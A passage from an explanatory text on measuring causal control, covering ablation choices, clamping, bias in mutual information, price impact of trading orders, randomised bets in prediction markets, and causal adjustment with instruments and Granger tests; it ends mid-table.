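An experimenter who removes an output must replace it with something, even if only silence, and the choice of replacement determines what the ablation measures.

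Suppose the thermostat that cancels the weather perfectly controls a heater whose levels each add one degree. In average weather, level 5 would hold the room at 20 degrees. The thermostat sets the heater to level 4 on warm days, when the weather adds a degree, and to level 6 on cold days, when the weather takes one away.

| What replaces the thermostat's output | Heater level | Room temperature |
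| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, the thermostat is working | 4 on warm days, 6 on cold days | 20 |
| Silence | 0 | 14 or 16 |
| The average | 5 | 19 or 21 |
| A random past value | 4 or 6, whatever the weather | 18, 20 or 22 |

Silencing the output shows that heating contributes five degrees. Replacing the output with its average keeps the heating but removes the adjustments, so it measures what the adjustments contribute. Replacing it with a random past value keeps the range of the adjustments but not their timing, so the heater makes wrong adjustments as well as missing the ones that were needed. The room is then at exactly the right temperature on half of all days and two degrees off on the rest.

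Switching off a thermostat's output tests whether the building needs heating. Replacing the output with its average tests how much the thermostat improves on a fixed setting. Replacing it with randomly chosen past values comes closest to the interventional measure of actual control, because the forced outputs keep their usual frequencies.

Some replacements are outputs that the system would never produce. This thermostat never chooses level 0 or level 5, and a rooster has no output halfway between a crow and silence. The thermostat often chooses level 6, but never on a warm day. Unfamiliar outputs may have effects that don't occur in normal operation. If the heating were switched off for a whole winter and the pipes burst, the flood would count as an effect of the ablation, even though preventing floods is not what the thermostat does from day to day.

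Fetsch and colleagues speculate that something like this happens in the brain. Other areas may detect that the suppressed neurons are behaving abnormally and turn to different sources of information. The ablation itself would then trigger the compensation that hides its effect, which could explain why the effect of suppression faded while the effect of stimulation didn't.

### Dose, timing and spillover

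Effects often have a threshold, so a small dose that has no effect is poor evidence about a large one. If someone turns down both pumps equally, the tank stays full until each delivers less than 3 litres a minute, a cut of 70%. In MT, Fetsch and colleagues saw a clear shift in choices only on trials where the light had cut neural activity by more than about 45%. Testing several doses is therefore more informative than testing one, especially when the result is no effect.

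The timing of a measurement can affect what an ablation appears to show. A late measurement can miss an effect because a backup has already compensated for it, and an early one can lead researchers to blame the wrong part. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a songbird whose behaviour suffered when researchers temporarily silenced one region of its forebrain. Silencing that region disturbed another area downstream, and the behaviour recovered once the downstream area had adjusted its activity. Someone who tested only in the first hours would have wrongly concluded that the silenced region was responsible for the behaviour.

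Spillover is the effect of a treatment on cases that are supposed to be untreated. Suppose a wide pipe joins two tanks that stand side by side, each with its own pump. If an experimenter stops one pump and compares the tanks, their levels will always be the same, even if both run dry. The difference between the treated and untreated tanks is zero, although the pump may be essential.

A single monkey's trials can also affect one another. If its brain learns to rely less on MT when the light is on, it may still do so on the next trial, when the light is off. The untreated trials then no longer show normal behaviour. Separate sessions reduce this problem, and Jeurissen and colleagues let their monkeys rest for at least three days after each inactivation. But a monkey's mood and skill vary from day to day. Katz and colleagues usually compared LIP sessions about a day apart, and they neither randomised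 their experiments nor hid the treatment from the investigators. They also ran sessions with salt water or no injection, which showed how much performance varied without the drug.

The best design depends on how long an effect lasts. If the effect ends with the trial, randomising every trial gives the most data. If it lasts for hours, the experimenter has to randomise whole days, and a thousand trials on one day count as little more than a single observation of the treatment.

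### Holding the surroundings still

An effect that persists inside an agent may have stayed there or left and come back. Suppose a prankster convinces someone that a 3 o'clock appointment is at 4, and an hour later the person still thinks so. They may have remembered the new time, or written it in a diary and read it again. To find out, the prankster could secretly keep the diary as it would have been without the prank. If the person still says 4 after reading "3 o'clock", the change must have persisted in their memory.

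LuValle and colleagues do this in simulations and call it clamping. Their main experiment uses a ring of 210 rule-following cells. Ten neighbouring cells are the agent and the other 200 are its environment. The program compares 32-step runs with and without a flip in one of the agent's cells. Then it repeats the flipped run, but at every step it resets all the outside cells to their values from the undisturbed run. Any difference that remains in the agent during steps 17 to 32 must have survived within the agent's own cells.

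The test separates whether a flip persists in the agent from whether it reaches the environment. If every cell keeps its value, the flip stays in the agent and never reaches the environment. Under a rule where every cell copies its neighbour, the flip moves out of the agent within ten steps, leaving no change in the agent.

Clamping blocks one route for the effect, but LuValle and colleagues found that it can increase the effect as well as reduce it. Kennaway's feedback controller is an example. If someone raises its heater setting, the room warms and the controller soon reverses the change. If an experimenter also clamps the temperature to the course it would have taken without the change, the controller never detects any warming and the setting stays raised. Clamping removes a correction that came through the environment, so subtracting the clamped result from the ordinary one doesn't give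 the size of the effect that returns that way.

LuValle and colleagues point out that a corrective mechanism may erase a disturbance because that is its function. A low retention score can therefore be a sign that the mechanism is working well.

### Information that comes from chance

As with the hallway button, chance associations make the estimate of mutual information too high, even in a perfectly designed experiment. If an output has |A| possible values, the external state has |E|, and there are N trials, the average error is about

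(|A| − 1)(|E| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With ten categories each and 1,000 trials, this is 81 / 1,386 = 0.058 bits. A heater with no effect would appear to carry that much information about the temperature.

The 81 comes from the table of trials, which has 100 cells. Once the row and column totals are fixed, only 81 of the counts can vary independently. When there is no real association, the estimate multiplied by 2N ln 2 approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with a mean of 81. Under that distribution, about one experiment in twenty with a useless heater would give an estimate above 0.074 bits.

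Ten times as many trials would cut the error to a tenth. Coarser categories also reduce the error, to 0.0007 bits with two of each and 1,000 trials. A ranking of outputs can therefore be wrong just because some have more categories than others. The formula becomes unreliable when most cells of the table contain only one or two trials.

Shuffling avoids the need for a formula. The experimenter keeps the list of outputs in order, shuffles the list of external states and recalculates the mutual information. This destroys any real connection but keeps the number of trials and the frequency of every value, so any remaining information is due to chance. Repeating the shuffle a thousand times gives a baseline and its normal range. If the heater scored 0.10 bits and the shuffled data averaged 0.058, the difference would be about 0.04 bits. Shuffled scores would typically vary by only 0.009, so a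 difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Passing this test is evidence only of an association. The rooster's thousand-day record of crowing would pass easily, since chance would add only about 0.00003 bits to its 0.127 bits.

The shuffle also has to match the way the experiment assigned its settings. Suppose a coin toss sets a heater to high or low for a week at a time, and a thermometer takes a reading every hour. A year contains 8,760 readings but only 52 coin tosses. Shuffling the hours would treat each reading as a separate experiment and make the baseline far too low, so the experimenter should shuffle whole weeks.

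Fetsch and colleagues used a related method to check whether the way they sorted trials could have produced an apparent effect by itself. They had sorted trials by how far neural activity fell, and activity in MT slightly predicts choices even without the light. So they took only the trials without the light, labelled a random half of them as if the light had been on, and sorted those in the same way. They repeated this 100 times and found, on average, a weak trend several times smaller than the one they had found with the light.

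## Does a trading algorithm's order flow predict prices or move them?

A trading algorithm's order flow usually both predicts prices and moves them. An algorithm buys shares because it expects their price to rise, and buying them also pushes the price up. The observed association between orders and prices combines the two effects. If most of it comes from good forecasting, sending more orders would have little effect on the price.

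### How a purchase raises a price

Most stock exchanges keep an order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell a share at stated prices. Suppose the highest offer to buy is at $9.99 and the book contains these offers to sell:

| Price | Shares for sale |
| --- | --- |
| $10.01 | 300 |
| $10.02 | 200 |
| $10.03 | 500 |

A market order is an instruction to trade immediately at the best prices available. If the highest bid is $9.99 and sellers are offering 300 shares at $10.01 and more than 100 at $10.02, a market order to buy 400 shares takes all 300 at $10.01 and another 100 at $10.02. The lowest offer is now $10.02, so the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer rises from $10.00 to $10.005. An order for 200 shares would leave the midpoint unchanged.

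*Behind the price* (2017) describes another way an order can move the price. Other traders see the purchase and revise their offers, perhaps because they suspect that the buyer knows something. This can happen even if the order was too small to use up the cheapest offers. It can also happen if the buyer knows nothing, because the other traders can't easily tell.

Prices can rise after an algorithm buys because it forecast the rise, even if its orders had no effect on the price. *Price Impact* (Bouchaud, 2009) gives three possible reasons why prices tend to rise after purchases: traders may correctly foresee the rise, their orders may reveal private information to others, or the extra demand may push the price up whether or not anyone has information.

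An experiment that sends orders at random can show whether orders move prices, but not whether they do so by using up offers or by changing other traders' beliefs. If traders only foresaw price changes, random orders would have no effect. If extra demand moves prices by using up offers, random orders would move them too. If orders reveal information, random orders would also move prices as long as they were anonymous, because other traders would mistake some of them for informed ones.

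### Observed impact and reaction impact

Bouchaud, Bonart and colleagues (2018), in *Price Impact*, a part of their textbook *Trades, Quotes and Prices*, divide the price change that follows an order into two parts:

observed impact = reaction impact + prediction impact

The price change after an order is the sum of reaction impact, which the order caused, and prediction impact, which would have happened anyway. An outsider with public data can measure only the sum. Many researchers call the sum "price impact", but here the term means reaction impact alone.

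*Microstructure Modes* (2024) defines reaction impact as a difference between two averages:

E[price change | order sent] − E[price change | order not sent]

The two averages cannot both be observed, because a trader cannot both send an order and not send it at the same moment. Researchers therefore often assume that the second average is zero, meaning that the price would not have changed on average without the order. This assumption is reasonable over a few seconds for a pension fund that is slowly building up a holding, but poor for an algorithm designed to forecast prices over the next few seconds.

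### A worked example

Suppose an algorithm trades one share once an hour. Let q be the number of shares it buys, in thousands, with sales counted as negative. Let r be the price change over the next hour, in cents, and let s be the part of that change that the algorithm foresees. Then

q = s + u

r = s + 0.2q + noise

Here u is the part of the order unrelated to the forecast, such as shares sold because a client needs cash. Every thousand shares bought raises the price by 0.2 cents. The variances are 1 for s, 0.25 for u and 9 for the noise, and the three are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

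The orders have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. An analyst who fits a straight line to the record of orders and price changes gets a slope of

Cov(r, q) / Var(q) = (1 + 0.2 × 1.25) / 1.25 = 1.0

The price rises by 1 cent, on average, for every thousand shares the algorithm buys. Reaction impact accounts for 0.2 cents of this and prediction impact for the other 0.8.

The price change has a variance of 10.45, and its squared correlation with the orders is 1.25 / 10.45 = 0.12. The observational control information is therefore

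−½ log₂(1 − 0.12) = 0.092 bits

If an experimenter draws the orders at random, with the same variance of 1.25, the orders no longer follow the forecast. They contribute only 0.2² × 1.25 = 0.05 to a total variance of 10.05, so the squared correlation falls to 0.005 and the interventional number is 0.0036 bits.

| | Ordinary trading | Random orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price change per thousand shares | 1.0 cents | 0.2 cents |
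| Information about the price change | 0.092 bits | 0.0036 bits |
| Trades needed to detect the association | About 60 | About 1,600 |

The slope falls to a fifth of its earlier value, and the information falls to about a twenty-fifth, because the information in a weak linear effect grows with the square of the slope.

The bottom row gives the number of trades needed for an 80% chance of detecting the association at the usual 5% significance level. For random orders, this is

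n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10 / (0.2² × 1.25) ≈ 1,600

The 10 is the variance in price changes that the orders don't explain. At six trades a day, the experiment would take just over a year, and the firm would earn nothing from its forecasts in the meantime. It could instead keep trading on the forecasts and add a small random amount to each order. If the random amounts had a variance of 0.25, the experiment would disrupt its trading far less but take about 8,000 trades.

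The firm also knows its own forecasts, which outsiders don't, so it could compare large and small orders sent on the same forecast. The slope among them would be 0.2. The comparison would take about 7,000 trades, because orders with the same forecast differ only by u. It would also give the wrong answer if the clients' reasons for trading were connected with the price.

Observed impact can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a fund tries to support a share by buying when it expects the price to fall, so that q = −s + u. The observed slope is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. In the data, the price falls after the fund buys, although each purchase makes the fall smaller.

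### Fast traders and the orders that follow

High-frequency traders are firms whose algorithms trade very often and usually hold their positions briefly. Critics accuse them of detecting other investors' orders and buying just ahead of those orders. If the critics are right, high-frequency traders' order flow should predict everyone else's.

Hirschey (2012), in *Predictability in Order Flow*, found such a pattern in trades on NASDAQ in 2009, when these firms accounted for about 40% of the volume. Hirschey ranked stocks by how heavily the firms bought them in a given second, counting only purchases at prices that sellers were already offering. Over the next 30 seconds, other investors bought about 28 more shares of a typical top-ranked stock than they sold. The prices of these stocks also tended to rise.

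The pattern remained when Hirschey looked at periods without news about the stock, to check whether the fast traders were simply reacting to news before anyone else. It also remained after Hirschey allowed for the tendency of other investors' purchases to come in runs. Some firms' trades predicted later orders better than others', and these differences persisted from month to month, as one would expect if some firms were better at forecasting or tried harder to do it.

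Another possibility is that the fast traders caused the later purchases. Their buying could raise the price, leading trend-following investors to buy too. Hirschey controlled for recent price changes and still found an association, which is evidence against this explanation. But other algorithms could respond to the trades themselves even if the price hasn't moved, and controlling for price changes doesn't rule that out.

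*Are high-frequency traders anticipating the order flow?* (Aquilina and Ysusi, 2016), written for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, tested whether fast traders get ahead of orders that investors split across exchanges. An investor who wants many shares often sends orders to several exchanges at once, and they arrive a few milliseconds apart. A fast trader could in theory see an order arrive at one exchange and reach the next exchange before the investor's order does. Aquilina and Ysusi examined 120 stocks on three trading venues in 2013 and found no evidence that this happened systematically. They suggest that the venues are too close together for a speed advantage to matter much, and that UK rules make it harder than in the US to guess where an order will go next.

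Over seconds and tens of seconds, the results looked more like Hirschey's. Fast traders became more active before other participants' large trades, and they bought shares whose prices rose during the next 30 seconds. Aquilina and Ysusi say that either anticipation or a faster reaction to public information would explain this. In the second case, the information causes both traders' orders, and the fast trader's order comes first without causing the slow trader's. Hirschey's news test makes the second explanation less likely for announcements about individual companies, but it doesn't rule out market-wide information, such as a sudden move in a share index.

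### The square-root law

Large investors rarely send a large order all at once, because the order book holds too few shares. They split it into many small "child orders" and send these over minutes, hours or days. Researchers call the whole sequence a metaorder. Its average observed impact follows a simple rule, known as the square-root law:

I = Yσ√(Q/V)

Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, and V is the number the whole market trades in a day. σ is the volatility, the typical size of a day's price change, and Y is a constant close to 1. Bouchaud (2019), in *Market Impact*, gives an example with Y = 0.5 and σ = 2%. An order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 0.5 × 2% × √0.01 = 0.1%. An order four times as large moves the price twice as much, by 0.2%.

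The effect is small compared with the price's ordinary movements. Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether an order buys or sells 1% of the day's volume, and that the whole 0.1% is reaction impact and lasts until the close. The flip would provide only 0.0018 bits of information about the day's price change, and detecting the effect with 80% power would take about 3,100 such orders. This is one reason most of the evidence comes from very large records of ordinary trading.

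The largest record, used by Sato and Kanazawa (2024) in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, covers every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. For each liquid stock, they fitted price impact to a power of order size, Qᵟ, counting a stock twice if it traded both before and after a change to the exchange's system in 2015. The average exponent over 2,299 cases was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. When they applied the same method to simulated markets with an exponent of exactly 0.5, the average was again 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. Most of the variation between stocks could therefore be due to limited data.

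Sato and Kanazawa repeated the analysis for 1,293 active traders and found an average exponent of 0.493. This result doesn't rule out a role for forecasting, because better forecasting could raise the constant in front of the square root and leave the exponent unchanged. They measured price changes during orders that people had chosen to send, so their law describes observed impact.

Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found the same law in 178 days of trading in Apple shares. To test whether the impact was genuine, Vasaikar randomly shuffled which trades were marked as purchases and which as sales. The price had moved in the direction of the metaorder 86% of the time before the shuffle, and did so 51% of the time after it. This rules out chance, but it doesn't show whether the trades moved the price or predicted its movement.

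### Is the impact mechanical or informational?

Economists have traditionally attributed price impact to the information that orders may carry. In the best-known model, published by Kyle in 1985, an insider hides among uninformed traders, and a dealer raises the price after net purchases because some may come from the insider. In this model, impact grows in proportion to order size. Many physicists who study markets think instead that impact is a mechanical response to extra demand.

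Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, make the mechanical case with Tokyo data from 2012 to 2018. They found that the square-root law already holds for single child orders, provided one waits a short time after each order. They explain it by the hidden supply of people who would sell if the price were high enough. Suppose there are hardly any such sellers at the current price and their number rises steadily with distance from it. If the price rises by x, the number of shares on offer up to that point is the area of a triangle, Γx²/2, where Γ is the steepness of the rise. A buyer who needs q shares must therefore push the price up by

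x = √(2q/Γ)

Dealers may pass the shares among themselves for a while, but the price has to move this far before a final seller appears.

Their main evidence is a scrambling test. They shuffled the traders' identities but left every order and price unchanged, then treated runs of orders with the same new identity as metaorders. These synthetic metaorders mixed child orders from unrelated traders, so no single plan or piece of private information lay behind them, yet they followed the same square-root law as the real ones.

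This is strong evidence against theories in which the market recognises a particular trader's metaorder and reacts to it. It is weaker evidence that the orders caused the price changes. Suppose good news leads ten investors to buy in the same minute and the price rises. Swapping the investors' names would change neither the purchases nor the price rise. In the worked example, too, shuffling the names on the orders would leave the observed slope at 1.0. Maitrier and colleagues also mention a 2010 experiment that sent completely random market orders, and say it supports their view. That is the right kind of test, but the results are unpublished, so other researchers can't judge how large or precise the effect was.

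Farmer and Zamani reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Mechanical vs. informational components of price impact*, using order-book data from the London Stock Exchange. They defined an order's mechanical impact as the effect it would have on later prices if nobody changed any later decision, and called the rest of the impact informational. The impact was entirely mechanical at first, but this part faded to zero. The informational part grew to a lasting level about twice the initial mechanical impact.

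The two groups mean different things by "mechanical". Farmer and Zamani hold other traders' decisions fixed, much as LuValle and colleagues clamp an agent's surroundings. Maitrier and colleagues count other traders' reactions as mechanical if they don't depend on information behind the order. If a dealer raises an offer after every purchase, whoever made it, Farmer and Zamani would call that reaction informational, while Maitrier and colleagues would call it mechanical. The interventional number includes the dealer's reaction in both cases. Farmer and Zamani's informational part also includes decisions that other traders would have made without the order, so not all of it is reaction impact.

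The law's origin was still disputed in 2026, when Bonart's *Diffusive in plain sight* derived it from the fact that price changes are very hard to predict. An unpredictable price behaves like a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. Bonart assumes that the price would be unpredictable with or without a given investor. The investor's impact is the difference between these two prices, so it should also build up like a random walk, and four times as many trades would have twice the typical impact.

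Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, reply that a random walk's typical distance grows while its average position stays at zero. The square-root law is about an average price change, since purchases raise the price more often than they lower it. For the typical distance to become an average change, market participants would have to detect when a metaorder starts. Bouchaud and colleagues estimate that if a metaorder made up 1% of trading, detecting it from the pattern of purchases and sales could take about a million trades. Bonart's answer is that market participants learn to recognise an investor's whole stream of metaorders. Bouchaud and colleagues say an isolated metaorder might not follow the law in that case, which doesn't seem to fit data from their investment firm. They are re-examining those data.

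They prefer an argument from volume. Suppose M unrelated metaorders of equal size make up a day's trading, so each has a size of V/M. If impact follows a power law with exponent δ, together they contribute this much to the variance of the day's price change:

M × Y²σ²(1/M)²ᵟ = Y²σ²M¹⁻²ᵟ

M drops out only if δ is one half. With any other exponent, Y would have to differ between markets with few metaorders and markets with many, but in practice it hardly does. Bouchaud and colleagues estimate that Y is about 0.32 by the end of the day, which would mean the average impact of metaorders accounts for about a tenth of the variance. They can't yet explain why this share should stay the same however many metaorders there are. The calculation would also hold if part of the impact were prediction, so it explains the law's shape better than its cause.

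Bouchaud and colleagues report that the price impact of uninformed metaorders peaks near the end of their execution and then mostly fades. A price rise that a trader correctly predicted has no reason to fade. So when an order's impact is measured over a longer horizon, a larger share of it is likely to reflect prediction.

### Replaying history in a simulated market

In a simulated market, researchers can run the same day twice, once with an order and once without it. Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models*, built a simulated market in which hidden information affects both the order flow and the price, much as s does in the worked example. They compared the impact estimated by the usual regression of price on order flow with the effect of imposed orders. When the hidden information had its strongest effect on the price, the regression overestimated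 the impact by about 68%. When it had no effect on the price, the regression underestimated the impact by about 43%, because the simulated price responded slowly and ordinary orders didn't last long enough to have their full effect. An analyst with only the regression result couldn't tell which error was larger.

Thumm and Chen trained a neural network on many simulated markets to predict the price under an imposed order. They tested it on ABIDES, a separate simulator with a full order book. The network estimated an average impact of 0.38 standard deviations of the price before the order. Replaying the simulation with and without the orders gave 0.28, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.50. The network's predictions for bursts of orders in real cryptocurrency and stock markets were plausible, but nobody can replay those markets to check them. Thumm and Chen state that the data alone don't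 determine the causal effect while the information stays hidden, so the network's estimates also depend on assumptions from its simulated markets.

*Microstructure Modes* shows how such assumptions can fail. Its model, trained on real order flow in a European share-index future, could predict roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in the volume of later purchases and sales, but less than 2% of the variation in price changes. When the researchers added an artificial buyer, the impact grew in proportion to the size of the order instead of its square root, and too little of it faded afterwards. Real purchases tend to follow other purchases because investors split their orders. The model had learned this pattern, so after an artificial purchase it predicted more purchases that the artificial buyer had never planned, and the researchers had to remove these by hand.

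### Bets made for no reason

Experimenters can afford to place orders in betting markets that are unrelated to any forecast. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, did this at horse races, where the odds depend on how much money people have bet on each horse. Camerer picked pairs of horses with similar odds, bet $500 or $1,000 on one horse in each pair, and later cancelled the bet. Cancelling the bet removed its direct effect on the odds, so any remaining difference between the two horses' odds had to come from other people's reactions.

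The bets had a slight tendency to attract more money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, who later ran a much larger experiment, Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes and their effect was gone within about 20. *Can Asset Markets be Manipulated?* (Camerer, 1996), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that bettors had not been misled. In the published version, Camerer says that some bettors inferred information from the bets and others did not. An average near zero is compatible with both accounts, since some people may have followed the large bet while others took the better odds on the remaining horses.

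During the 2000 US presidential election, Rhode and Strumpf (*Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, 2006) placed random bets in the Iowa Electronic Markets, where traders buy contracts whose value depends on the result. Two markets depended on the candidates' vote shares, so they could bet in one and use the other as a control. Their bets made up about 2% of all trading. Prices moved sharply at first but usually returned to their earlier level within a few hours, and the control market hardly moved. With only 15 bets, however, the experiment could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

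Rhode and Strumpf also studied suspected manipulation in 2004 on TradeSports, an online betting exchange. On 15 October, one investor's sales drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Three minutes after the sales ended, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. After a 13-point fall in September, the price took about 45 minutes to recover. Nobody randomised these sales, so news could explain the falls, but the quick recoveries make that unlikely. The October sales cost about $20,000 and attracted wide press coverage, which the investor may have wanted.

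### Effects that lasted for two months

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, got a very different result from 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. A price of 40% there means roughly that the market gives the event a 40% chance. For each market, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly chose whether to push the price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 points or do nothing. They then tracked how the resulting 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets changed.

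Their standard errors also allow a rough estimate of the interventional number. They imply that prices varied for other reasons by about 5 points after a week, 10 after a month and 16 after two months. Suppose a fair coin chooses between raising and lowering the price, and later prices are normally distributed. For someone who knows the price before the bet, the coin would carry about this much information about the later price:

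| Time after the bet | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Information about the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 7.3 points | 0.3 bits |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 0.07 bits |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 0.02 bits |

Between the first week and the sixtieth day, the gap shrank by about a quarter, but the information fell by more than nine tenths. The bets were still moving prices nearly as much, but two months of other events had made those prices much harder to predict. The 60-day gap also includes markets where the outcome was already known, so a bet couldn't change the final price.

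Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that some traders learned from the altered price, taking it as evidence about the event. Their results fit this explanation, since the effect faded more in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site where traders could find another estimate. It also faded more in markets with more traders and more activity.

Inattention could also produce a lasting effect. An automated market maker sets Manifold's prices, which change only when somebody trades. The average market in the experiment had only 27 traders, and its volume over the previous day was about 25 units of the site's currency, worth 25 cents. If nobody trades in a market for a week, the whole 5-point shift will remain, even if nobody believes the new price. A follow-up experiment in markets where people could exchange their winnings for dollars gave broadly similar results,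 so the lack of cash prizes probably wasn't the main reason the effect lasted.

### What thin markets say about large ones

These experiments show that a trade with no information behind it can move a price, so trades in the markets tested do more than forecast prices. The direction of the effect is probably the same on stock exchanges, where anonymous orders also use up offers and other traders also have to guess why somebody is buying.

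The size and duration of the effect are harder to generalize to stock markets. Rasooly and Rozzi spent up to 200 units of Manifold's currency, or $2, on each bet, which is as much as eight times the average market's trading on the previous day. In the stock market, an order for even 1% of a day's volume is large. Busy markets also have more people ready to profit from a mistaken price. The quick recoveries in Iowa and on TradeSports, and the weaker lasting effects in Manifold's busier markets, suggest that the effect of an uninformed trade in a major stock would fade much sooner than two months. Bouchaud and colleagues' evidence on uninformed metaorders also supports this.

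The share of a particular algorithm's observed impact that is prediction depends on how well the algorithm forecasts, so an experiment with random bets can't measure it. Two algorithms could send orders of the same size to the same exchange and have the same reaction impact, yet the better forecaster's orders would carry far more information about the price. To separate prediction from reaction, a firm has to randomise some of its own algorithm's orders or find occasions when something unrelated to the price changed them.

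## When can the causal number be found without an experiment?

An analyst can calculate the interventional number from an ordinary record if the record includes everything that influences both the output and the external state, and if the agent sometimes emitted each output in each set of circumstances. The arithmetic is easy, but knowing whether the record is complete enough is much harder. Researchers who checked such calculations against experiments in online advertising often found large errors.

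### Comparing like with like

Suppose a shop advertises on a website, and half of the website's users already intend to buy from the shop. The website's software is good at spotting these people and shows the ad mostly to them. The ad raises everybody's chance of buying by two percentage points:

| | Share who see the ad | Buy after seeing it | Buy without seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users who intend to buy | 80% | 50% | 48% |
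| Other users | 20% | 6% | 4% |

Four in five people who see the ad already intended to buy, so their purchase rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 6% = 41.2%. Only one in five people who don't see it intended to buy, so their rate is 0.2 × 48% + 0.8 × 4% = 12.8%. The raw gap is 28.4 percentage points, about fourteen times the ad's real effect.

To remove the error, the analyst compares users who have the same intentions, then averages the results according to how common each intention is among all users. This is the adjustment formula:

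p(e | do(a)) = Σ p(e | a, z) p(z)

The sum runs over the values z of the common cause, which in this example is the intention to buy. For the shop,

p(buy | do(ad)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 6% = 28%

p(buy | do(no ad)) = 0.5 × 48% + 0.5 × 4% = 26%

The adjusted gap is 2 points, which is correct. In the ordinary record, the ad carries 0.077 bits of information about whether a user buys, compared with 0.0004 bits if a fair coin decides who sees it.

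The formula works only if z covers every common cause. If wealth affects both who sees the ad and who buys, the analyst has to record wealth as well as intent to buy.

Every output also has to occur in every circumstance, a condition that statisticians call overlap or positivity. If the website showed the ad to everyone who intended to buy, the record would contain no one who intended to buy but didn't see the ad, and the 48% in the table would be unknown. The perfect thermostat doesn't meet this condition because it never turns the heater up on a warm day.

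An analyst can also adjust for too much. Lizier and Prokopenko give Pearl's "back-door" criterion, which rules out adjusting for any variable that the output affects. Suppose the ad works mainly by bringing people to the shop's web page. Comparing only people who had visited the page would then hide most of the ad's effect.

Adjustment is most trustworthy when the analyst knows how the agent chooses its outputs. For example, a trading firm knows how it chooses its orders, so it can compare orders sent on the same forecast.

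### Why a bigger sample doesn't help

A website can't observe intentions directly. Suppose the analyst instead has a clue, such as a user's recent searches, that classifies 80% of users correctly. Among users whose searches suggest they will buy, 47.4% of those who see the ad buy, compared with 26% of those who don't. The gap of 21.4 points is the same among the remaining users, so after adjustment the ad still appears more than ten times as effective as it is. Even a clue that classifies 95% of users correctly leaves a gap of 9.1 points.

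The error remains because users with the same searches still differ in whether they intend to buy, and the ad goes mostly to those who do.

The estimate of 21.4 points would have a standard error of about 0.9 points with 10,000 users and about 0.09 with a million. The extra users would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the right answer, which is 2. A larger sample reduces random error, but this bias depends on which variables the analyst has.

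### Instruments and natural experiments

An instrument is a variable that changes the output and has no other connection with the external state. An analyst can use it to estimate the output's effect on that state without measuring the common causes of the two.

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) describes a retailer's campaign in which Facebook randomly assigned users to a test group, who could see the retailer's ads, or a control group, who couldn't. Only 37% of the test group saw one, since some people didn't log in and the retailer didn't win every auction for advertising space. Who saw an ad therefore wasn't random, but the random assignment can serve as an instrument.

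In the test group, 0.045% of users bought something, compared with 0.033% in the control group. (The researchers multiplied all rates by a random constant to hide the real ones. This doesn't affect percentage increases.) If the assignment affected purchases only through the ad, the 37% who saw the ad must account for the whole difference of 0.012 points. The ad therefore raised their purchase rate by 0.012 / 0.37, which is about 0.033 points when calculated from unrounded data. They bought at a rate of 0.079%, so without the ad the rate would have been about 0.046%. The ad therefore increased their purchase rate by 73%, a figure advertisers call the lift.

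The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through the output. It would fail if the retailer had also emailed discounts to the test group. Even when it holds, the calculation gives the ad's effect only on people who saw it. It doesn't show how the other 63% would have responded, so it doesn't determine p(e | do(a)) for all users.

In a natural experiment, something other than a researcher changes the output. Suppose the server that runs a trading algorithm crashes for an hour. An analyst could compare the price during that hour with the price at similar times when the algorithm was trading. This comparison is valid only if the crash had nothing to do with the market, which would not be true if a rush of trading overloaded the server.

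Gordon and colleagues point to similar accidents in advertising. Facebook slows a campaign that is spending its budget too quickly. A yogurt company and a luxury car maker may bid for the same user's attention, so the yogurt company's budget can determine who sees the car ad. That budget has no bearing on who buys a car.

Adjustment also depends on accidents like these. Without them, users who were alike in every relevant respect would always see the same ads, so we couldn't compare similar users who saw different ones. An ideal record would therefore include every common cause but leave some of the variation in the output unexplained.

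### Does the output improve a forecast?

Researchers who have neither a full list of common causes nor an instrument often rely on the order of events. The Granger causality test, named after the economist Clive Granger, compares a forecast of the external state based only on its own past with one that also uses the output's past. If the second forecast is better, the output "Granger-causes" the external state.

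Transfer entropy measures the improvement in bits:

T(A → E) = H(Eₜ₊₁ | past of E) − H(Eₜ₊₁ | past of E, Aₜ)

Lizier and Prokopenko describe transfer entropy as an extension of Granger causality to nonlinear relationships. The two are equivalent in a linear system with normally distributed errors, where an output that halves the variance of the forecast error has a transfer entropy of half a bit.

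An output can pass this test without controlling the external state if the two have a common cause. For example, a falling barometer improves a forecast of rain even for someone who knows when it has rained in the past, because the air pressure changes first and affects both the barometer and the rain.

Lizier and Prokopenko call the formula above apparent transfer entropy. Complete transfer entropy also conditions on the other causes of the external state. If the analyst had an accurate record of the air pressure, the barometer would add nothing to the forecast, so its complete transfer entropy would be zero.

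### Rule 54

Lizier and Prokopenko compared these measures with a causal one in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update at once. They used rule 54, under which a cell changes its state if at least one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise stays the same. They measured how much information a cell's left neighbour carries about the cell's next state, and compared it with information flow, Ay and Polani's interventional measure.

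| Measure | What the calculation holds fixed | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
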